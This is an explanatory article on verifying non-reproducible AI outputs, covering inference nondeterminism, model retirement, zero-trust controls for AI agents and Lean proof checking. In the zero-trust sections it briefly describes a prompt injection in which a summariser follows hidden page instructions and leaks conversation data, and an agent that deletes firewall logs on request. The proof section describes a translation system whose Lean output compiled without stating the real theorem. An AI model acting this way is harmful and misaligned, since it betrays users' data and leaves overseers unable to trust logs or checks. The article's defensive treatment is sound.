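# Verifying AI-generated outputs that cannot be reproduced, and the logging and monitoring this requires

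## Why an AI run often cannot be repeated

The usual way to verify a result is to redo the work and compare. An accountant adds up a column a second time, a laboratory follows another's published method and looks for the same effect, and a programmer who receives a bug report runs the program on the same input to reproduce the failure. The person checking does not need to trust whoever did the work first or know in advance what the answer should be.

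Generative AI systems, which produce text, program code or images on request, often cannot repeat an earlier output. The same request can bring a different answer a minute later, and within a year or two the system that answered may no longer exist. Software teams rerun old tests to find out whether a change has altered a program's behaviour, but they cannot tell when the output also varies on its own (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*). Auditors in finance, healthcare and law may need to reproduce a model's exact response.

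A run is one occasion on which an AI system takes an input and produces an output, including any tools it uses on the way. Suppose a lawyer gives a language model a lease, asks how much notice the tenant must give, and gets a page of explanation ending in "sixty days". The lawyer could ask whether the answer is correct, whether it came from the model and settings stated by the provider (the party that supplies the system), and whether the run is reproducible, meaning that the same input and settings would give the same output again. These are separate questions for the lease, but they are nearly the same question for a pocket calculator, so people tend to confuse them. Anyone can settle the notice period by reading the lease, without a rerun. A rerun that matched the whole page word for word would be good evidence about which model wrote it, but it would not make the notice period any more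 certain.

### Sampling, temperature and seeds

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step, inference (the computation by which a trained model produces an output) gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The scores become probabilities through the formula

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting, the temperature. The system draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step on the longer text. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. A low one piles them onto the front-runner.

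This randomness is deliberate, and in principle easy to remove. Software calculates its random numbers from a starting number, the seed, so reusing the seed produces the same random numbers. The user can also set the temperature to 0, which by convention means always taking the highest-scoring token.

Not every provider lets users set these controls. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature the user supplies, without returning an error. OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. Even where the setting works, it does not do what one would expect.

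### Why temperature 0 is not enough

A clear demonstration comes from Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct.

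The explanation begins with how computers add. They store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed count of significant digits together with an exponent. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250, because the exact sum, 1,253.4, needs five. Since the machine rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. In the double-precision arithmetic of an ordinary computer:

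```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1
```

The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Near that size, consecutive numbers in this format are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 has no effect and the subtraction then gives zero.

Inference consists largely of long sums, and the order in which the numbers are added depends on how busy the server is. A graphics processor (GPU) is fast because it does many calculations at once, and providers keep it full by processing many customers' requests together in a batch. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide up the work differently for small and large batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that must add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request on a chip with two processing units. When the batch holds one request, the kernel splits the sum between the units so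 that neither sits idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When the batch holds four requests, each unit takes whole requests and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. If the four numbers are 1e20, 0, −1e20 and 0.1, the same request gives 0 when processed alone and 0.1 when processed in a batch of four.

In a real model, the discrepancy usually affects only the last few digits, which is harmless unless two tokens are nearly tied, but near-ties are common. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), later published at the NeurIPS conference as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word. Every later token depends on the text so far, so one difference leads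 to more. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared 350 requests processed alone with the same requests processed under load. The two versions often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

The same request can give different results because the server processes it in a batch with other customers' requests, and that batch varies. Engineers used to attribute the variation to concurrency, on the theory that thousands of GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and the machine adds up their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues gave roughly this explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes and corrects. If concurrency were the cause, multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly should give varying results, but He's test does this 1,000 times and finds the same bits each time. Some kernels do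 add results in order of arrival, but the computation that turns a text into token scores normally uses none of them. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server would therefore produce the same results. Customers cannot control or see what others are sending, however, so repeating a run this way would require replaying the other customers' traffic too. Moving from GPUs to ordinary processors does not solve the problem, because the batch still varies.

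### How far the answers move

The correction does not affect the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, because they varied the conditions directly. They ran four models at temperature 0 in twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. The effect was worst for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and so give a small difference more room to grow. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only 7 bits for the fractional digits, the accuracy of one such model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its responses to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy figure calls for some caution, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and one answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On the larger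 MATH500 test, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. Even so, the responses to over 90% of the MATH500 examples diverged somewhere. With 32-bit numbers only 2.2% did, but the runs took twice the memory and time.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, more recently isolated this gap between steady scores and changing text. They gave the model Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school-level mathematics problems and varied only the load on the server. The wording of the response changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. The effect can be ignored when measuring how good the model is, but someone who reran one of these problems to confirm a particular response would more often than not get different text.

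### Batch-invariant kernels and their price

If the variation comes from a changing order of addition, fixing the order removes it. A kernel is batch-invariant when a request's result does not depend on how many other requests are processed with it. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels for the three inference operations that involve long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention). With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The method also works above temperature 0 if the user fixes the seed.

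Fixing the order of addition slows inference, because the kernel cannot use whichever split would be fastest for the current batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds on the standard version of vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server. They took 55 seconds with the new kernels, and 42 seconds after some work on attention. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another open-source server. Zhao and colleagues later measured a larger slowdown, with a single generation step for 32 requests going from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds.

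Making one request repeatable also slows down other users' requests. On the server that Gond and colleagues tested, eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to go through the slow kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. They suggest this may be why operators mostly reserve deterministic mode for debugging and verification.

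Engineers have since reduced this slowdown in several ways. Gond and colleagues let the server generate at full speed, recheck recent tokens in a batch of fixed shape, and roll back when the check disagrees. Zhao and colleagues process each incoming prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size, which cuts their 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 built batch-invariant kernels into their own system and describe the overhead as minimal in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs change when the server switches from one kernel to another as the batch grows. Their system fixes the choice of kernel before the server starts. It runs at 1.04 to 1.17 times normal latency per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. With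 so small a slowdown, speed is no longer much of an argument against repeatable inference, at least for an operator willing to tune each deployment to its traffic.

Operators today have a more modest option in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which the documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels beta. One environment variable turns it on for recent NVIDIA GPUs and certain AMD and Intel chips, and the page warns that it reduces speed. The page also lists models on which the developers have validated the mode. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested it by comparing the raw token scores of paired runs, bit for bit, while varying the batch, how the server split the prompt, and how it reused earlier work. On Llama 3.1 8B, which is on the list, all 784 comparisons matched. On Gemma 3 4B, which is not, only 209 matched with one attention kernel and 447 with another. Qin and colleagues do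 not call these mismatches bugs, since the mode may still do what its developers intended. But an auditor could not assume that turning it on makes a Gemma 3 4B run repeatable.

Batch invariance also holds only for one arrangement of hardware and software. Different generations of GPU round differently inside their matrix units, and the server picks different kernels for each. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* explains that the number of GPUs sharing a model also matters, because it changes how the partial sums are combined. In research, Cooper and colleagues obtained identical bits from three generations of NVIDIA GPU for the model's linear layers, where most of the arithmetic happens. Without such a fix, repeating a run requires the same type and number of GPUs and the same software version.

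### What no kernel repairs

Repeating a run also requires that the model still be available. *When the Model Retires* (2026) contrasts AI models with software libraries, where users can keep an old version for as long as they like. When a provider shuts down a hosted model, every request to it fails. OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1, to shut down on 23 October 2026. Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice.

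Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of cases, the model had been retired by the time the paper appeared or was due to be retired within two years of publication. This figure probably understates the problem, because they left out papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which doesn't identify the model to rerun.

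A model's retirement would matter less if users could keep a copy, but for most of these papers they cannot. Commercial models with closed weights accounted for 77.7% of the mentions, and users cannot download the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Open weights help, but less so if the work went through a hosted service. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight open models through one company's service, asking each to pick out the rules and conditions in a set of prompts. Within ten weeks the company had withdrawn four of the eight. Copies of their weights may survive elsewhere, but Sarkar had measured the models as that company served them, with whatever settings it used, and the company no longer offers them. Much of the analysis can still be checked only because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs.

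A model can also change while keeping its name. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models over 18 months on the same task, predicting a property of materials called the band gap. A backend change by OpenAI on 20 November 2024 shifted the typical error by nearly half a unit within a day. Sarkar notes that an unannounced revision looks just like ordinary nondeterminism from outside.

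Most AI products put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's request, and many providers do not publish theirs. Even a small change to this prompt can alter the output. The standard template for Llama 3.2, for example, inserts the current date into the system prompt. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, outputs that should have matched diverged on up to 37.6% of prompts, and the effect looked like a hardware fault. They could trace the cause and hold the date constant because the template is open. If the provider of a hosted assistant changes an unpublished system prompt, customers cannot inspect it to find the cause.

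The visible input can also disappear. A user may delete a conversation, or a hospital may destroy a scanned letter when its retention period ends, while the summary that the model wrote remains in someone's file. Without the input, even a deterministic server cannot repeat the run.

Runs by AI agents are even harder to repeat. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and whatever each tool returns becomes input for the next step. If an agent researches suppliers on Monday and recommends the cheapest, by Thursday a price may have changed, a page may have moved and the search engine may rank its results differently. The same model, on the same hardware and with the same seed, would then receive different input at its second step, and the run would diverge from there. Repeating a run may also be unsafe, because if the agent placed an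 order on Monday, a faithful rerun would place another.

### A repeatable answer can still be wrong

Even if an operator removes all of these obstacles, a repeatable output can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues, who give the strictest definition of deterministic inference in this literature, state that a system can meet it while producing output that differs from what the model should compute. They mean errors in the system running the model, but a model that runs correctly can also give a wrong answer, and repeating the run would reproduce it.

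Sarkar's data can be used to compare consistency with accuracy, because the prompts contained marked rules that a correct answer had to include. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, gave slightly more consistent answers across repeated calls than the much smaller Ministral 3 (an average overlap of 0.80 against 0.77), but its answers included 84% of the marked rules, compared with 94% for the smaller model. Across seven models, consistency and accuracy tended to rise together, but much of that pattern came from a single model that scored poorly on both.

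In an experiment by Xin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B running in SGLang's deterministic mode produced the same text for all 1,319 problems at every load. It scored 93.6% each time, failing the same 84 problems. Some of those failures may be due to errors in the answer key, because scores were around 96% on a corrected version of the test. The rest are the model's mistakes, and rerunning the requests will reproduce them word for word.

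## Trust but verify and zero trust, applied to AI output

Someone who cannot check an AI output by repeating the run must still decide how far to rely on it and what to check instead. Security specialists faced a similar decision about people and computers long before generative AI, and two of their rules now appear in advice on AI systems. Under "trust but verify", an organisation relies on a party by default and checks its work afterwards, often by sampling. Under "zero trust", it trusts no user, device or program by default and checks every request before granting it.

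### A proverb and its critic

"Trust but verify" is a Russian proverb that US President Ronald Reagan made famous in English. On 8 December 1987, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Reagan quoted the proverb in his *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), and Gorbachev answered, "You repeat that at every meeting." To verify compliance, the treaty let each country station inspectors in the other's territory and carry out several other kinds of on-site inspection, so neither government had to rely on the other's word alone.

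Zero trust began partly as an attack on how computer security practiced "trust but verify." The name comes from John Kindervag's *No More Chewy Centers* (2010), a report for the research firm Forrester. Companies at the time protected their networks with strong outer defenses, but anyone who got past them could reach almost everything inside. Security professionals compared this to an M&M, crunchy outside and chewy in the middle. Kindervag called "trust but verify" a joke because security professionals trusted a lot but verified very little, since verification was hard.

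Kindervag gives no figures for that charge, but he describes a case. Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus, and a crime ring offered him $60 for every credit report he could provide. He programmed a laptop to download them automatically. Cummings left the job in 2000, but the downloads continued until 2002, by which time the ring had stolen about 30,000 identities and caused at least $2.7 million in direct losses. The bureaus never noticed, but one of their customers, Ford Motor Credit, found the scheme by reviewing its bills and looking into complaints.

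Kindervag also argued that his profession had misread Reagan. He wrote that the treaty succeeded because each side watched the other closely, and that "there was no trust." The treaty's inspection terms support his claim about watching. His own rule, "verify and never trust", is closer to what the two leaders signed than to what network managers were doing in 2010. Forrester's later article *A Look Back At Zero Trust* gives the slogan as "Never trust, always verify". Always verifying takes little effort when computers do the checking, and Kindervag expected to automate much of it, but verifying a paragraph of text takes far more.

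### How zero trust decides on a request

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned the slogan into a design in its Special Publication 800-207. There Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, credit Kindervag with the term but trace the idea further back, to a US defence project called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, a group that in 2004 publicised the weakness of relying on a network's outer wall. They describe the aim as making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the defender assumes an attacker has already entered. Least privilege means giving each party only the permissions its task needs. Their seven tenets, in plainer words, are:

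1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs securing, including traffic inside the company's own network.
3. A requester gets access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege that will do the job.
4. The decision follows a policy that takes account of current facts, such as who is asking, from what device, at what time, and whether the behaviour is unusual.
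5. The organisation monitors the security of all its equipment and trusts none of it inherently.
6. Checks on identity and permission come before access, and continue during the session.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its equipment, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

Rose and colleagues call these an ideal that few organisations will reach in full.

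Three components make and enforce the decision. A policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource. It forwards the request to a policy administrator, which works with a policy engine. The engine applies the organisation's rules, grants or refuses the request, and logs the result. The administrator then signals the enforcement point to open or close the connection.

Rose and colleagues compare an "implicit trust zone" to the boarding area of an airport. Passengers go through one checkpoint and then mingle in the boarding area, where everyone counts as trusted until they board. The aim of zero trust is to make such zones as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to what it protects, as if each aircraft had its own scanner at the door.

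The design is easy to apply to AI agents because NIST's definition of a requester includes applications and other non-human entities. Engineers have adapted it in four main ways.

### Model output as untrusted input

The simplest adaptation applies zero trust to the text a model passes to other software. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, covers this in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. Its first recommendation is to treat the model like any other user, with a zero-trust approach, and to validate its output before another program acts on it, because anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a tool summarises a web page, follows instructions hidden in it (a prompt injection), and sends sensitive parts of the user's conversation to an attacker's server.

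The defences are decades old. Suppose a model extracts a customer's name from an email and a program looks that name up in a database. If the program pastes the name directly into its database command, an attacker can write a "name" that ends the command and begins a new one, such as an order to delete a table. A parameterised query sends the command and the name separately, so the database treats the name as data whatever it contains. Similarly, a website can encode a model's answer before displaying it, so that any hostile code appears as text instead of running in the reader's browser.

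These measures stop data from turning into commands, but they do not limit the commands a model is allowed to write. OWASP gives the example of a chat feature that writes database queries for its users. If a user asks it to delete every table, the resulting query can be well formed. Stopping it requires either inspecting the query or denying the feature permission to delete tables.

### An identity for each agent

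The second adaptation gives each agent its own identity and permissions. It comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the US agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend giving every agent a distinct cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates, and keeping a registry of approved agents. The system then refuses any agent or key not in the registry. Each agent gets only the permissions its approved tasks require and cannot change them itself.

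The agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent. A company gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and thereby gains the power to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. In a second scenario, an agent that installs software updates has permission to write anywhere on a computer. Someone outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it applies the patch and deletes the logs. Least privilege would have prevented the deletion even though the agent misjudged the request. The agencies also advise denying agents any write access to logs.

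### Checking at the tool call

An agent affects the outside world through tool calls, the structured requests by which it asks other software to send an email, change a record or pay someone. The tool call is therefore the natural place for a checkpoint. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a shift from access control to action control. Access control governs which data an agent may read. Action control also governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them, and it applies at the moment of action. They insist on distinguishing a model's output from an agent's decision and an agent's action; output that recommends a payment, for example, does no harm until a program makes the payment.

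A permission can become outdated after it is checked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a support agent whose system checks permissions only at start-up and then reuses the result. When an attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, the system keeps applying the old approval. The attacker reaches account functions that should have required a new check, then moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies therefore call for a policy decision on each action.

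Checking each action also suits systems whose behavior varies between runs. An agent's past good behavior is weaker evidence about its next request than it would be for ordinary software. A checkpoint at the tool call does not rely on that evidence, because it evaluates the current request and needs no second run for comparison.

### Separating the generator from the checker

The fourth adaptation has different parties generate and check the output. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues found this practice in interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), held with 18 senior practitioners in March and April of that year. Six worked in safety-critical or regulated fields such as telecoms, defence and banking, three in the public sector, eight in enterprise software and one in aviation. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and chose people for variety, so the study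 can show that a practice exists and why people adopt it, but not how common it is.

They use the term "containment-based trust" for treating the model as untrustworthy and trusting the surrounding system instead. A manager of a national government's digital services described a rule called "zero trust LLM", under which the language model never receives citizens' real personal data because other software masks it first. About 94% of that organisation's development staff use generative AI every day, while its managers are still writing the policies for it. A defence architect keeps facts in a conventional data layer and uses the model only to interpret them. One practitioner in educational technology has a second model check the first.

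A telecoms architect wanted different AI systems to produce the code and the guardrails around it, just as software teams avoid having developers test their own work. If one system writes both the code and its tests, the architect argued, the tests will repeat any misunderstanding in the code: "you test what you implemented and not what you should." The national agencies recommend a related check, in which a secondary agent validates new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out.

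Containment is expensive, according to Bosch and colleagues, because it can require duplicate models, separate data stores and a more complicated system to maintain. Organisations that can tolerate more errors often choose the cheaper approach of using the system, measuring the results and correcting it. The researchers call this operational trust, and it is equivalent to "trust but verify". An aviation practitioner whose software schedules airline crews saw generative AI as a continuation of the opaque optimisation programs that airlines had relied on for decades, and said the important thing in both cases is to keep measuring the outcome.

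### A refund, step by step

An invented example shows where the two rules differ. An online shop uses an agent to answer customers, and its policy is to refund damaged goods but exchange goods sent in the wrong colour. A customer writes that a £45 lamp arrived in green instead of blue. The agent misreads the complaint, drafts an apology for a damaged lamp, and calls the refund tool with the order number, the amount and the reason "damaged". The shop lets the agent issue refunds of up to £100 without human approval.

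| Check | Rule | When | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output handling | Zero trust | As the draft leaves the model | Format of the request; any code hidden in the text | Pass |
| Identity | Zero trust | Before the tool call | The agent's certificate and role against the registry | Pass |
| Second model | Zero trust | Before the tool call | The stated reason against the refund policy | Pass |
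| Policy decision | Zero trust | At the tool call | Order, customer, amount, payment card and earlier refunds | Pass |
| Sampled review | Trust but verify | Within a week, for one refund in 20 | The customer's message against the draft | Fail, if the sample includes this refund |

The refund goes through, and every check before it worked as designed. The request came from the right agent, concerned a real order, stayed under the limit and returned the money to the card that paid. If the amount had been £450, or the card a different one, the policy engine would have stopped the request. But it had no information showing that the lamp was intact. The second model received only the policy, which allows refunds for damaged lamps, and the stated reason, which was that the lamp was damaged. It could have caught the mistake if the shop had also given it the customer's message.

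The reviewer finds the error by reading that message, so the shop must have kept it. By then the customer has the money, and the shop may decide to let them keep it. But the shop can still correct the agent's instructions before many more customers receive the wrong remedy.

### An authorised request can rest on a false statement

The lamp example shows the main weakness in the analogy. Rose and colleagues list what a zero trust system checks about a request: the level of confidence in the requester's identity, whether that level is enough for this resource, whether the device is secure, and whether anything else should change the assessment. These checks determine who may do what, but they can't establish whether an AI's output is true.

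OWASP also separates improper output handling, which concerns what happens when other programs receive a model's text, from overreliance, which concerns how much people depend on its accuracy. The national agencies treat accuracy as a separate problem too, and warn that AI agents may pass invented statements to other agents that accept them as true. This could happen even if every agent had a valid certificate.

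Some writers extend zero trust to content. In *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want systems to validate every data request, tool call and message between models. They also want every input and output treated as potentially malicious and formally verified, which means proving mathematically that it meets a specification. This can work for a tool call, since a computer can check a specification such as "no refund may exceed the price paid". Nobody has a specification for whether an apology describes the right complaint. It is reasonable to distrust the apology by default, but doing so does not provide a way to check it.

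*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) applies zero trust to a different sort of claim, a company's assurance that it controls its AI systems properly. The proposed framework collects evidence automatically instead of asking staff to fill in forms, using temporary read-only access to check how systems are configured. For privacy, this access excludes the content of prompts. An auditor could therefore learn that a refund limit is switched on, but not that the agent misread an email about a lamp.

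Zero trust does limit the damage from errors it cannot detect. The shop's agent can make any number of mistakes about lamps, but no single mistake can cost more than £100 without a person's approval. An engineer told Bosch and colleagues about a similar safeguard on a $5 million underwater vehicle. The engineer's colleagues had extended the vehicle's autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. In a later trial, it went off course after the third obstacle, and its fail-safe kill switch stopped it. The switch could work even if nobody had foreseen or understood the fault.

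### Which checks to run every time

"Always verify" is practical for actions because a computer can compare a certificate or an amount in a fraction of a second. People take much longer to read and check output. If the shop issues 2,000 refunds a day and a reviewer needs three minutes for each, checking them all takes 100 hours of work a day. Several of the software companies told Bosch and colleagues that validating AI output falls on people and that this work is growing faster than their capacity to do it.

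Checking a sample of one in 20 cuts the work to five hours. It will miss any particular mistake 95% of the time, so it does little to protect an individual customer. It is much better at finding mistakes that recur. If the agent mishandles 1% of refunds in the same way, or 20 a day, the chance of at least one appearing in the sample is about 64% on the first day and over 99% within a week. The reviewer still has to recognise the mistake but does not have to know in advance what to look for, whereas the policy engine can apply only the rules that someone has written.

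Kindervag objects that people promise to verify and then do not. That is a good objection to informal checks, but a weaker one to a fixed sample with a named reviewer, because a missed week is easy to notice. Delay is the harder problem. According to Bosch and colleagues, operational trust works when feedback comes quickly and fails when errors are silent or when one bad output would be catastrophic. A shop can absorb a week of mistaken £45 refunds, but a hospital needs to know much sooner than that if an agent is ordering the wrong dose.

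So a sensible arrangement strictly controls every action and checks a sample of the content. Where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, it checks the content before the action is taken. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend something similar. They want several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes, and several agents and a human to approve those with high stakes. They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which is stricter than many companies will like.

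Some checks can also move from reviewers to the policy engine. If the shop records the colour of each lamp it dispatches and requires the agent to include the colour ordered in its request, the policy engine can compare the two and flag a probable exchange before any refund goes out. This takes a fraction of a second instead of three minutes of reading, and it covers every order. Reviewers then handle the questions that can't be settled from records, such as whether a lamp in a photograph broke in transit or the customer dropped it.

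## Checking the output against proofs, tests and sources

A person or a program can judge some outputs without repeating the run that produced them. Any procedure for doing this is a checker. For example, if a model reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, one multiplication confirms it wherever the factors came from, even if the model has since been retired. How much a checker can verify depends on the output. Proof checkers can verify a precisely stated piece of mathematics almost completely. Tests verify part of what a program does, and checking a paragraph's sources may still leave the reader to judge its main claim.

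### Formal proof

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which is slow and sometimes fails. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a computer verified it in November 2026.

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. The best-known software for this is Lean, introduced in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result. The proof's author writes both the theorem and the proof as code. Lean's kernel, the core program that does the checking, accepts the proof only if it follows from the definitions, earlier theorems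 and axioms that the code declares.

This kind of check suits AI-generated mathematics particularly well. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an internal model. Outsiders could not have repeated the runs because they had no access to the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) also reports that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used. Lean, a proof checker, can verify a formal proof without the model or the prompts. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean.

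The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because all three withdrawals came from a single error and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

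### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one the author meant. Xena gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The faulty version makes the claim for all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean requires only that a statement be well formed, so the faulty version still compiles, but no proof of it would compile.

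Trying to prove a theorem tends to expose a mistake that makes it false, but not one that makes it too easy to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a standard theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum, meaning that some point is at least as high as every other. Swapping the order of two phrases turns this into the claim that for every point, some point is at least as high, which is true of any function because each point is as high as itself. Lean would accept the trivial proof, and a careless reader could mistake the altered claim for the real theorem.

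Automatic safeguards catch only some of these mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system that translated papers into Lean. Its output repeatedly compiled without stating the full theorem, and each safeguard the developers added missed the next failure. The system first produced an empty file, then a definition that was just "true", then a correct definition with no theorem attached. Later it translated only one direction of a two-way claim.

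In OpenAI's manuscripts, anyone who compares the two statements can often see the gap. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A similar gap appears in six papers that OpenAI posted in December 2026 on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist.

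Comparing statements can save a great deal of reading. For an OpenAI release of ten results, a reader had twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. But a short statement may depend on long definitions. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. According to Xena, the statement depends on around 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Some of these define the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

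A Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct, because the AI system may have found a different argument that Lean accepts. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. It also proves that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't stop an expert from checking a particular one. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof if its statement is right, but anyone reusing the written argument still has to check it.

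Some experts worry about such mistakes entering shared libraries, where a later proof can build on a theorem that does not mean what its name suggests. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes large-scale formalisation but warns that rushing it could do lasting damage.

### Can the checker itself be wrong?

The official Lean manual advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. In everyday use, blue ticks in the editor show that the kernel has accepted a proof. They appear even if the proof depends on an earlier result that has a gap, so users should also run a command that lists every assumption. For suspect proofs, the manual recommends the comparator tool. A trusted person first writes a file containing the statements to prove. The tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, confirms that its statements match the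 trusted file exactly, and can run the proof through several independently written kernels. It does not detect a theorem that is misstated in the trusted file.

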